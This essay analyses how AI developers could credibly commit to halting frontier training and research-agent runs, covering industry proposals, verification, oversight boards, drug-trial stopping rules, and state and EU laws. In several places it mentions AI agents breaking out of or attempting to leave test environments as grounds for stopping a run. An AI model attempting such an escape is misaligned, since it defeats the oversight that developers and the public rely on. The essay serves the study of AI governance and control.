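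On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
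- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above set levels of capability could not go into training or use without matching gains in safety and security.

These principles bind nobody unless Congress acts. The essay also described steps Anthropic was already taking that put it at some disadvantage. It put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, that would use up half its lead. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff from capabilities work to safety and security. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research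 meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research can go ahead.

Amodei presented these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise. The steps also don't depend on what rivals do. Constantin notes that a day before the essay, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI improving itself.

The waiting period gives a rough idea of how much more a company might accept if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. A company that trained four models subject to the wait each year would spend 56 days waiting under Anthropic's rule and 240 to 360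 days under the proposed law. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic wanted to start with a short wait, since Amodei wrote that the 14 days may grow.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want these limits to evolve and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new level of capability. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because requiring developers to prove that their safeguards work could stop one that has none. But the limits can always move, and there is no rule about who moves them, so the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point.

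### Objections to a joint slowdown

The most serious practical problem is verification. Anthropic said in Quartz in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that companies would have a strong incentive to defect secretly because whoever continued could take the lead. Concealment lowers q in the two-player table.

Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators check whether each company is keeping its promises. They could confirm to every company that the others had stopped, without revealing how capable anyone's models were. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In a joint halt, rivals could penalize a breach by resuming work, but only if the evaluators were free to tell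 them about it.

Rivals can also resume by mistake. Suppose two developers halt for a year, and each has a 5% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. The halt then has a 29% chance of lasting the year. If the monthly chance of error is 1%, that rises to 79%. Verification therefore has to clear honest companies as well as catch dishonest ones, and a company that wants to resume research shouldn't interpret ambiguous evidence itself.

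Companies in other countries pose a different problem, because US evaluators can't enter a Chinese laboratory without China's consent. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks the US lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter export controls on chips to protect that lead. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

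This reply works for a delay of six weeks but less well for a long series of delays. If a quarter of the waiting time under the proposed law turned into lost progress, a company that trained four frontier models a year would lose two to three months a year to any foreign rival that didn't wait. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in a comment on the July statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may still be good. The two positions are compatible if the domestic rules are mild enough to stay in force until other countries join.

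Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact to hold back better products could look very similar. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Common safety standards are probably easier to defend than a shared limit on speed. Each company could also publish its own conditional policy without an agreement, as Anthropic did in its appendix, though a regulator might still suspect a pact if several companies did this at once.

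Critics also argue that the conditions are an excuse. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists one complaint about the July statement that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself. Karpf points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Trent argues that slowing work at the frontier would protect the companies already there from new competitors.

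One reply to the first complaint is that, as the two-player table shows, a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still lose by stopping alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote under the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can manage a short halt on its own, so the argument is a much better excuse for refusing to stop for a year than for refusing to stop for a month. As for the moat, Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small newcomers but could still hold back a company trying to overtake the leaders.

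A condition is less likely to be an excuse if the developer states in advance what evidence would make it stop. Anthropic partly does this by promising to match its rivals if they are all careful, but it doesn't specify what would count as strong evidence that they are. OpenAI's clause allows it to do less in some circumstances but doesn't commit it to doing more when rivals improve.

### How far an agreement could reach a single run

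Rivals have little reason to care whether a developer stops a hopeless run on time, since the developer is mostly wasting its own money. An agreement would therefore cover only runs that are dangerous or that speed up AI research, and those are hard to detect from outside. Inspectors could look for a large training run by tracking chips and computing power, but they would probably miss a research agent's run, because even one as large as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort uses only a small share of a leading developer's computing power.

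The two-player table also applies only if a rival can respond before the cheater gets the full benefit. The Navier–Stokes agents needed 88 hours, so a rival that learned of such a run a week later would be too late. For a single run, q is the chance of detecting it before it ends, which may be close to zero without somebody inside the company.

Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to a rule on research agents that others could copy and check. It delays when a new model may start capabilities research but doesn't limit how long each run lasts, and 14 days is long enough for nearly four 88-hour runs. An evaluator with access to the company's records wouldn't have to judge whether a run had gone on too long, because one record of the new model doing capabilities research on day 10 would show a breach. The company could still decide that a model doesn't advance the frontier, or describe a search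 for better training methods as safety research, so the evaluator would have to read what the agents were doing.

Evaluators couldn't read everything, but they could inspect runs at random, say one in ten. If a developer needed four forbidden runs to gain its advantage, evaluators would have a 34% chance of inspecting at least one of them, just above the one third required in the table. A developer that needed only one forbidden run would go undetected nine times out of ten.

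## Boards and committees with the power to stop

An evaluator can report a forbidden run, but someone with authority has to end it, and most people with that authority want the work to continue. A developer that doubts it will be willing to stop later can give the decision to someone with different goals.

### Appointing someone stricter

Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), a paper about central banks, makes the classic case for delegating this kind of decision. A central bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed to their wages. Workers learn to expect this and ask for more, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A promise of low inflation would help, but once wages are fixed the bank would want to break it. Rogoff's answer is to appoint a central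 banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and then not interfere.

In a simplified version, each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point. The public would like output to be 2 points above normal, and shocks typically move it by 2 points. The public's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between actual and desired output. If the banker gives the square of that gap a weight of w, where the public gives it 1, inflation averages 2w%.

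| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as the public's | 2% | 10 |
| 1/3 | 0.7% | 6.9 |
| 0 | 0% | 8 |

The public does better with either of the stricter bankers than with one who shares its views. But the strictest isn't the best, because a banker who cares only about inflation does nothing when a shock throws people out of work.

A safety delegate has the same drawback. In the earlier example of a training halt, two more weeks of training were worth 50 to the developer, and another break-out would do damage of 300 to the developer and 700 to outsiders. Suppose the chance of a break-out starts at 30% and halves every week as engineers fix flaws. The developer would restart on day 6. A delegate who counted all the damage would wait until day 18, and one who also gave training only half its value would wait until day 25, a week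 too long. If the training were worth 400, perhaps because hospitals needed the model, it shouldn't stop at all, since the expected damage is 300 at the start. The stricter delegate would still halt it for four days.

Susanne Lohmann (1992) proposed a compromise in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. The government keeps the right to overrule the central banker but incurs a penalty if it does. The banker can be strict in ordinary times but gives way in an emergency, knowing that the government would otherwise overrule the decision.

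Bennett McCallum (1995) objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* that delegation only moves the problem. A government that can break a promise about inflation can also break its promise not to interfere with the central banker. A delegate therefore helps a developer only if removing or overruling the delegate is harder than breaking the original promise.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

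OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and the Foundation's directors choose the committee's members. In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, it agreed the committee's powers with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

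This discretion lets the committee respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. But outsiders can't tell when the committee should have acted, because no published condition requires it to act.

The strongest measure the Delaware agreement names is halting a release. The committee's remit includes development, so it might be able to demand a pause in training, but the agreement doesn't state this explicitly. It also doesn't mention stopping an agent's run. OpenAI can use a research agent in-house without ever releasing it, and the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was unreleased when it did the work.

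Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee in 2025. He sat on the Foundation's board but only observed meetings of the company's board. Every other Foundation director, including Altman, sat on both boards. To address this overlap, the Delaware agreement requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. The same people must therefore apply different priorities to one kind of decision, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

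The Foundation's board could presumably overrule the committee by changing its members. Altman sat on the committee for its first few months in 2024. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse a decision by the company's leaders.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had, citing confidentiality, and OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restarts of 2026. The committee has a smaller role in changing the rules. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff and executives can propose updates and the legal department runs the process. The committee sees material changes "for oversight" but has no stated right to reject them.

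### Anthropic's trust and its responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to Rogoff's central banker in one respect, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, who once ran the US central bank. The others were a global health executive, a national security specialist and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms, whereas a full term on the board of the US central bank lasts fourteen years.

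The trust can't directly stop a release, a training run or an agent. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's share filing rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or in setting strategy. Their main power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block major decisions, though it would probably have to do this through those directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trust time to press its directors to object.

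The trust has been slow to use even this power. When loops wrote in early October, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, was normally entitled to break a tie. So the trust went about five months without the majority it was entitled to. There is no public record of it removing a director. Anthropic's rules also required the board to consult the trust before removing the pause clause in February 2026, so the trust either accepted the change or failed to prevent it.

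Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has direct authority to approve decisions to develop or release models and to settle how to interpret the policy. Under the policy's April 2026 version, the officer and the chief executive rule on risk reports, and the board and the trust normally learn of their decisions afterwards. Together, the two executives could halt a release or a training run, and presumably an agent's run too. The policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. Neither executive is publicly known to have used the position to halt anything.

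The officer is also a poor match for Rogoff's banker. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the post from another founder in October 2024. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at November's offering price of $83. A halt that knocked 10% off the share price would cost a founder about $2 billion on paper. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, so the personal loss would be nearer $400 million. People with that much at stake can still put safety first, but they lack the detachment that makes delegation useful.

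| | Who appoints it | What it can halt | Who can overrule it | Known halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | A release, and perhaps training | The Foundation's board | None made public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | A large enough group of stockholders under the 2023 terms | None made public |
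| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Anthropic | A release, training or probably an agent's run | Probably the board | None made public |

At Anthropic, the trust has most of the independence, while executives have most of the day-to-day authority. Only OpenAI's committee has both a stated power to halt something and a chair from outside the company. Neither arrangement is quick enough for an 88-hour run unless an employee reports a problem on the first day.

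Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board hears about these reports every quarter, and at least one director must be available to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026, Anthropic made regular briefings of its Long-Term Benefit Trust a formal requirement.

### The test of November 2023

OpenAI's board has used its formal power against the company's leadership once, and the attempt failed within five days. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this because the board controlled the company on behalf of the non-profit, and neither Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, nor the other investors had a vote.

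After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that deal in doubt. Altman returned four days after his dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

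The directors were in a weak position because the work could continue without them. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and it would soon have had most of the staff. If the board had held firm, it might have been left in charge of a company with few employees. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions. OpenAI's directors had the right to decide but lacked effective control, because the people they needed to carry out their decision could leave for Microsoft.

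The case is weaker evidence about safety halts than people sometimes assume. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. The directors also gave very little explanation. Staff might have accepted a halt if the board had shown them evidence of danger, particularly if the halt didn't threaten their jobs or shares. Stopping one agent's run would threaten neither. Directors are most likely to face a revolt if they try to halt a flagship model for months, and any committee member who remembers 2023 may settle for requesting more safeguards.

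### What the sale of shares changed at Anthropic

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public about three years later, with a structure that makes it very hard for investors to force out the leadership. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the seven founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Those matters include electing every director the trust doesn't choose, so the trust and the founders can together fill the whole board. Ordinary stockholders, in Anthropic's words, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

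This protects a halt from investors who want to end it, provided the founders support the halt. If the founders want to continue, ordinary stockholders can't help the trust stop them. Mowshowitz goes further and concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

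Before the sale, a large enough majority of stockholders could already change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this power could deter the trustees even if stockholders never used it, and criticised Anthropic for keeping the exact terms secret. Anthropic has since filed the trust and founder agreements publicly with its S-1, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

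Anthropic employees other than the founders receive a new class of stock with votes on a few matters. They lose the stock if they join a competitor, Rijo reports. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, and their power came from threatening to leave together. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, but they would lose their votes if they carried it out.

Other protections are less reassuring. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills.

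The founders' special share disappears once their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as the founders leave.

Listing has also made it easier to sue the directors. Delaware law lets stockholders sue over a public benefit corporation's failure to balance profit against its other duties if they hold at least 2% of its shares. In a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $28 billion. Investors could use this right to challenge a halt as easily as a failure to halt, though courts give directors without a conflict of interest wide discretion.

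### Monitoring boards in drug trials

Medicine has a more developed version of the outside decision-maker. In a large drug trial, a data and safety monitoring board examines the results while patients are still taking the drug. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. Unlike the sponsor, which is usually the drug's maker, they see which patients received the drug. They then recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

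In December 2006, Pfizer was testing the heart drug torcetrapib in some 15,000 patients, and had spent about $800 million on it. The trial's monitoring board found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug the same weekend. It may have done so to avoid enormous lawsuits. But its managers hadn't been able to see the deaths accumulate, so they had no chance to talk themselves into waiting for more data.

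The board normally works with limits that the trial's designers set before the first patient enrolled. These limits matter because repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. A single test with the usual 5% error rate will wrongly show an effect in 5% of trials of a useless drug. If the board applies the same test at five points during the trial, that figure rises to about 14%.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming offered a solution in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979), a stopping limit that is very strict at first and relaxes as data arrive. With five equally spaced checks, the board stops the trial at check k if the difference between the groups exceeds 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance.

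| Check | Share of data collected | Difference needed, in standard errors | Chance of one this large if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm across all five checks stays at 5%. The difference in deaths in the torcetrapib trial was about 2.7 standard errors, which would have crossed this limit at the third check but not the second. Boards often require less evidence of harm than of benefit to stop a trial, because waiting for near-certainty about harm leads to more deaths.

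A developer could copy the written limits for many research runs. An agent testing whether a new training method beats the old one will often report a lucky result if it checks after every batch of experiments and stops at the first good one. An O'Brien–Fleming limit would prevent most of these errors. Monitoring boards also end trials for futility, for instance when the chance of a clear result by the planned end has fallen below 20%. This resembles the lab's cutoff for a problem its agent probably can't solve.

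Limits for danger are harder to write. A trial compares two groups of similar patients and counts something definite, such as deaths. A research agent usually has no comparison group, and the worst outcome may be something that has never happened before. The limit would have to count warning signs instead, and a single sign as serious as a confirmed attempt to leave the test environment might be enough to require a stop.

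A developer could keep interim results from the managers who can grant more time, but not from all its staff. Engineers need to read an agent's logs to catch a break-out, and OpenAI's staff improved the Navier–Stokes effort by acting on early results. The monitoring board could tell the managers only whether it recommends continuing, which would give them less evidence for arguing that success is close. This would be easier to arrange for a long series of experiments than for a search for a proof, where news of a breakthrough spreads quickly.

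Independent members would be the simplest feature to copy. Developers already give some outside evaluators access to their work, and they could pay board members a fixed fee whatever the result. But the members would have to work much faster than members of medical boards, which often meet only every few months. Five equally spaced checks on an 88-hour run would come less than 18 hours apart. A developer would need people on call, or would need to let software apply the limits and ask the board's permission before restarting.

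Most drug-trial boards formally only advise, and the sponsor may reject their advice. It rarely does so, partly because a regulator will later examine the full data and can reject the drug. An AI developer can use the results of an agent's run without regulatory approval, so it could ignore its monitoring board at much less risk.

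## Laws and auditors that could hold a developer to its rule

An AI developer could give its stopping rule some of the backing that regulators give drug-trial boards by promising somebody outside the company, such as an insurer or a government, that it will follow the rule or pay a penalty.

### Promises to a third party

Suppose a lab agrees to pay an insurer 10 if an agent runs past its deadline. When the deadline arrives, running the agent for five more days would be worth 4 to the lab, so the penalty should be enough to make the lab stop it. But the insurer earns nothing if the lab stops. If the insurer cancels the penalty for a fee of 2, each of them gains 2, so anyone who expects them to make this deal will ignore the contract.

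Dewatripont, one of the two economists behind the soft-budget model, analysed this weakness in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988). In his example, a company signs a contract with its workers that would keep production high if a competitor entered the market, hoping that the threat of a glut will keep competitors out. If one enters anyway, the company and its workers both gain by agreeing to produce less. When the company and its workers have the same information, competitors foresee the new agreement, so the contract does not deter them.

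The contract can work if one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the insurer thinks five more days are equally likely to be worth 4 or 12 to the lab. If it lowers the penalty from 10 to just under 4, the lab will pay in either case. If it keeps the penalty at 10, the lab will pay only when the days are worth 12, so the insurer will receive 5 on average. The insurer therefore keeps the penalty at 10, and a lab that values the days at 4 stops on time.

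In *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) show that a contract can also survive renegotiation if the third party can't see what a rival has done. If the lab asks for relief because a competitor has just released a product, an insurer that can't check the claim has a reason to refuse. They also describe research showing that a publicly announced contract can influence outsiders even if the parties may later rewrite it in secret, but only under some kinds of competition.

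A developer that wants to bind itself therefore needs a third party that is hard to persuade and impossible to pay off. A state comes close, because its officials can't lawfully sell an exemption. OpenAI has made promises to two states in its agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but the agreement covers who may halt a release rather than when a research agent's run must end.

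### What the laws and the EU code require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, and the European Union has a voluntary code. The main duties in the state laws apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework duty does not cover models trained with fewer calculations, however capable they are.

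| | Must the developer follow its own framework? | What must it do when it changes the framework? | Does any provision require a halt? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Yes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes | The same | Only if the developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
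| Illinois, SB 315 (framework duty and audits from 2028) | Yes | The same | Only if the developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, if it has signed | Add a changelog and send the update to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

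California's law requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and handles the use of its models inside the company, but it doesn't have to include a promise to stop. The law doesn't require a halt even after a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills somebody. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens more deaths or serious injuries.

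New York originally went further. The version of its law signed in December 2025 prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to the summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Its fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), cut both fines by 90%. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer bans dangerous releases. A developer may not develop or operate a large model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, not whether the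 model is safe.

Illinois copied most of these duties in July 2026 and added an annual audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the fines apply to a company that breaks its own framework and that only the attorney general can seek them. Members of the public can't sue under the Illinois or New York law, so neither law gives the people a run puts at risk a promise they can enforce.

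The EU code comes closest to requiring a halt. Signatories to the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria, which must be part of a "state-of-the-art" framework and which the AI Office can challenge. Companies don't have to sign. They may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the binding law behind the code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model and order its recall.

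A recall takes a product off the market, which does little to stop a research agent that works only inside the company. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so an unreleased model like the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof may fall outside it. The state laws cover internal use, but only where it could contribute to a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of these rules would require a developer to end a run that was only wasting money.

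### A promise the developer can rewrite

Critics could say that the state laws enforce a promise that the developer is free to change, and the laws' texts largely support this. Suppose a lab's framework says that an agent must stop on day 22. That morning, the lab can amend the framework, let the run continue to day 27, and publish the new text and its reasons on day 52. The lab had to buy the insurer's consent to change their contract, but it can change its framework without anyone's consent and doesn't have to announce the change until the run is over.

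SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be a good one, and no state official has to approve it. Anthropic removed its pause clause about eight weeks after the law took effect. Even if the law covered the document that contained the clause, it required only that Anthropic publish the new text and an explanation within 30 days, which Anthropic did at once.

The EU's changelog duty is a little stronger. Signatories must record how and why they changed a framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. An official could then object within about a week, though an 88-hour run might already have finished. Neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it has changed, which helps explain why so many revisions are unannounced. Zhu recommends requiring such a list, because a company can explain why it changed a framework without saying what changed. A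 full list would make weakened commitments easier to spot, but a list that arrived a month later would be too late to stop a run.

A company can also keep its strictest promises out of the document that the law covers. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, but the instruction to halt development at Critical is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same level of hacking ability, but says only that OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is too high. It implies, but doesn't state as a rule, that such a model wouldn't be approved for further development either. It applies only "in some cases" to models used solely inside the company.

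If OpenAI ignored the halt clause, California's attorney general might argue that the two documents together make up its framework, because OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices. The attorney general could also rely on the law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Either case would be harder to win than one about a clause in the designated framework.

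Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changes the company says it made.

The laws still do more than the critics suggest, because a developer must follow its existing framework until it amends it. A manager who quietly lets a run pass a written limit may therefore be breaking the law. This makes a secret waiver riskier than a published amendment, which is useful because outsiders can at least argue about an amendment. But the legal duty to follow the framework also gives companies a reason to write vague limits, or to include a power to waive them, so that managers never break the text.

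A developer could commit itself in advance by using its legal duty to comply with its framework. It could write into the framework that any change applies only to runs that begin at least 60 days after it publishes the change, including changes to the 60-day delay itself. Amending the rule during a run and acting on the amendment in that run would then probably be a violation. The law would help the developer commit, but only to the extent that the fine deters it from breaking the rule.

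### The fine and the cost of a delay

Anthropic spends $54 million a day on research computing. California's maximum fine for one violation would cover about 27 minutes of that spending, and New York's $1,000 daily fine for operating without a disclosure statement would cover less than two seconds.

If a halt left a tenth of that computing idle for two weeks, it would cost $76 million. The real loss may be much smaller, because other work can use the machines. If other projects recovered 85% of the value, in line with OpenAI's experience when it restricted Astra, the halt would still cost $11 million, or 11 times the fine, not counting any losses from falling behind rivals. A developer that cared only about money would therefore continue the research and pay the fine.

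The comparison would change if a court counted each day as a separate violation. Fourteen days would then cost up to $14 million in California and $40 million in New York. Neither law specifies how to count a breach that lasts for days. New York's legislators wrote "for each day" into the penalty for a missing disclosure statement but not into this one, so a court might well treat the whole episode as a single violation.

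The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Three per cent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, many times what a two-week halt of this kind would cost. But the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, not just the voluntary code. A signatory that breaks the code does, however, lose its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

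Even a small fine can matter if it comes with a court ruling that the developer violated its own framework. People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word when it removed its pause clause, and a ruling would be harder to dispute. In the earlier formula for reputation, a permanent loss of trust cost the developer $10 billion. If a ruling raised the chance that people noticed a broken promise and reacted to it from 50% to 80%, it would add $3 billion to the expected cost of breaking the promise, or 3,000 times California's fine. This estimate assumes that customers care about such rulings, and the growth of Anthropic's revenue after February suggests that many may not.

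Someone also has to tell the attorney general about a violation. California protects employees who report a violation of the law, including a breach of the company's framework, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report during a run, so they could be faster than any auditor. A researcher who runs agents but has no safety duties may not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

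### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

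All of this is voluntary, including the dates. The accord imposes no fine for missing a deadline, but companies are under some pressure because missing one would embarrass them in front of an administration that buys their products and regulates their chip exports. Under the deadlines, the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have common standards to audit against. An auditor could spend that month learning how a company works, but if it began judging the company straight away, it would have to use the company's own rules or invent some.

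Congress could make audits compulsory. A discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act", from two members of Congress from different parties, would have the government license and supervise the organisations that audit large developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing would address a weakness in the White House accord and the Illinois law, which let a developer pick its own auditor and switch to a more lenient one the following year.

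### What an auditor would need

Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety rules, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no such requirement. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

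An auditor checking a stopping rule for research agents would first need to know what the rule was before the run began. Otherwise a lab could extend a run to day 27 and then produce a document giving day 27 as the limit. The lab should therefore register the rule with somebody outside the company, including the start date, the budget, the stopping condition and the names of those who can grant more time. If the details are secret, the lab can instead register a hash, a short code that software calculates from the document. Changing a single word changes the code, so the auditor can later confirm that the lab has produced the original document.

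The registration would also have to define a run. Otherwise, a lab could end a run on day 22, start a "new" one on day 23 and give the agent all its old notes. A simple remedy is to count any work that reuses those notes on the same problem as part of the first run.

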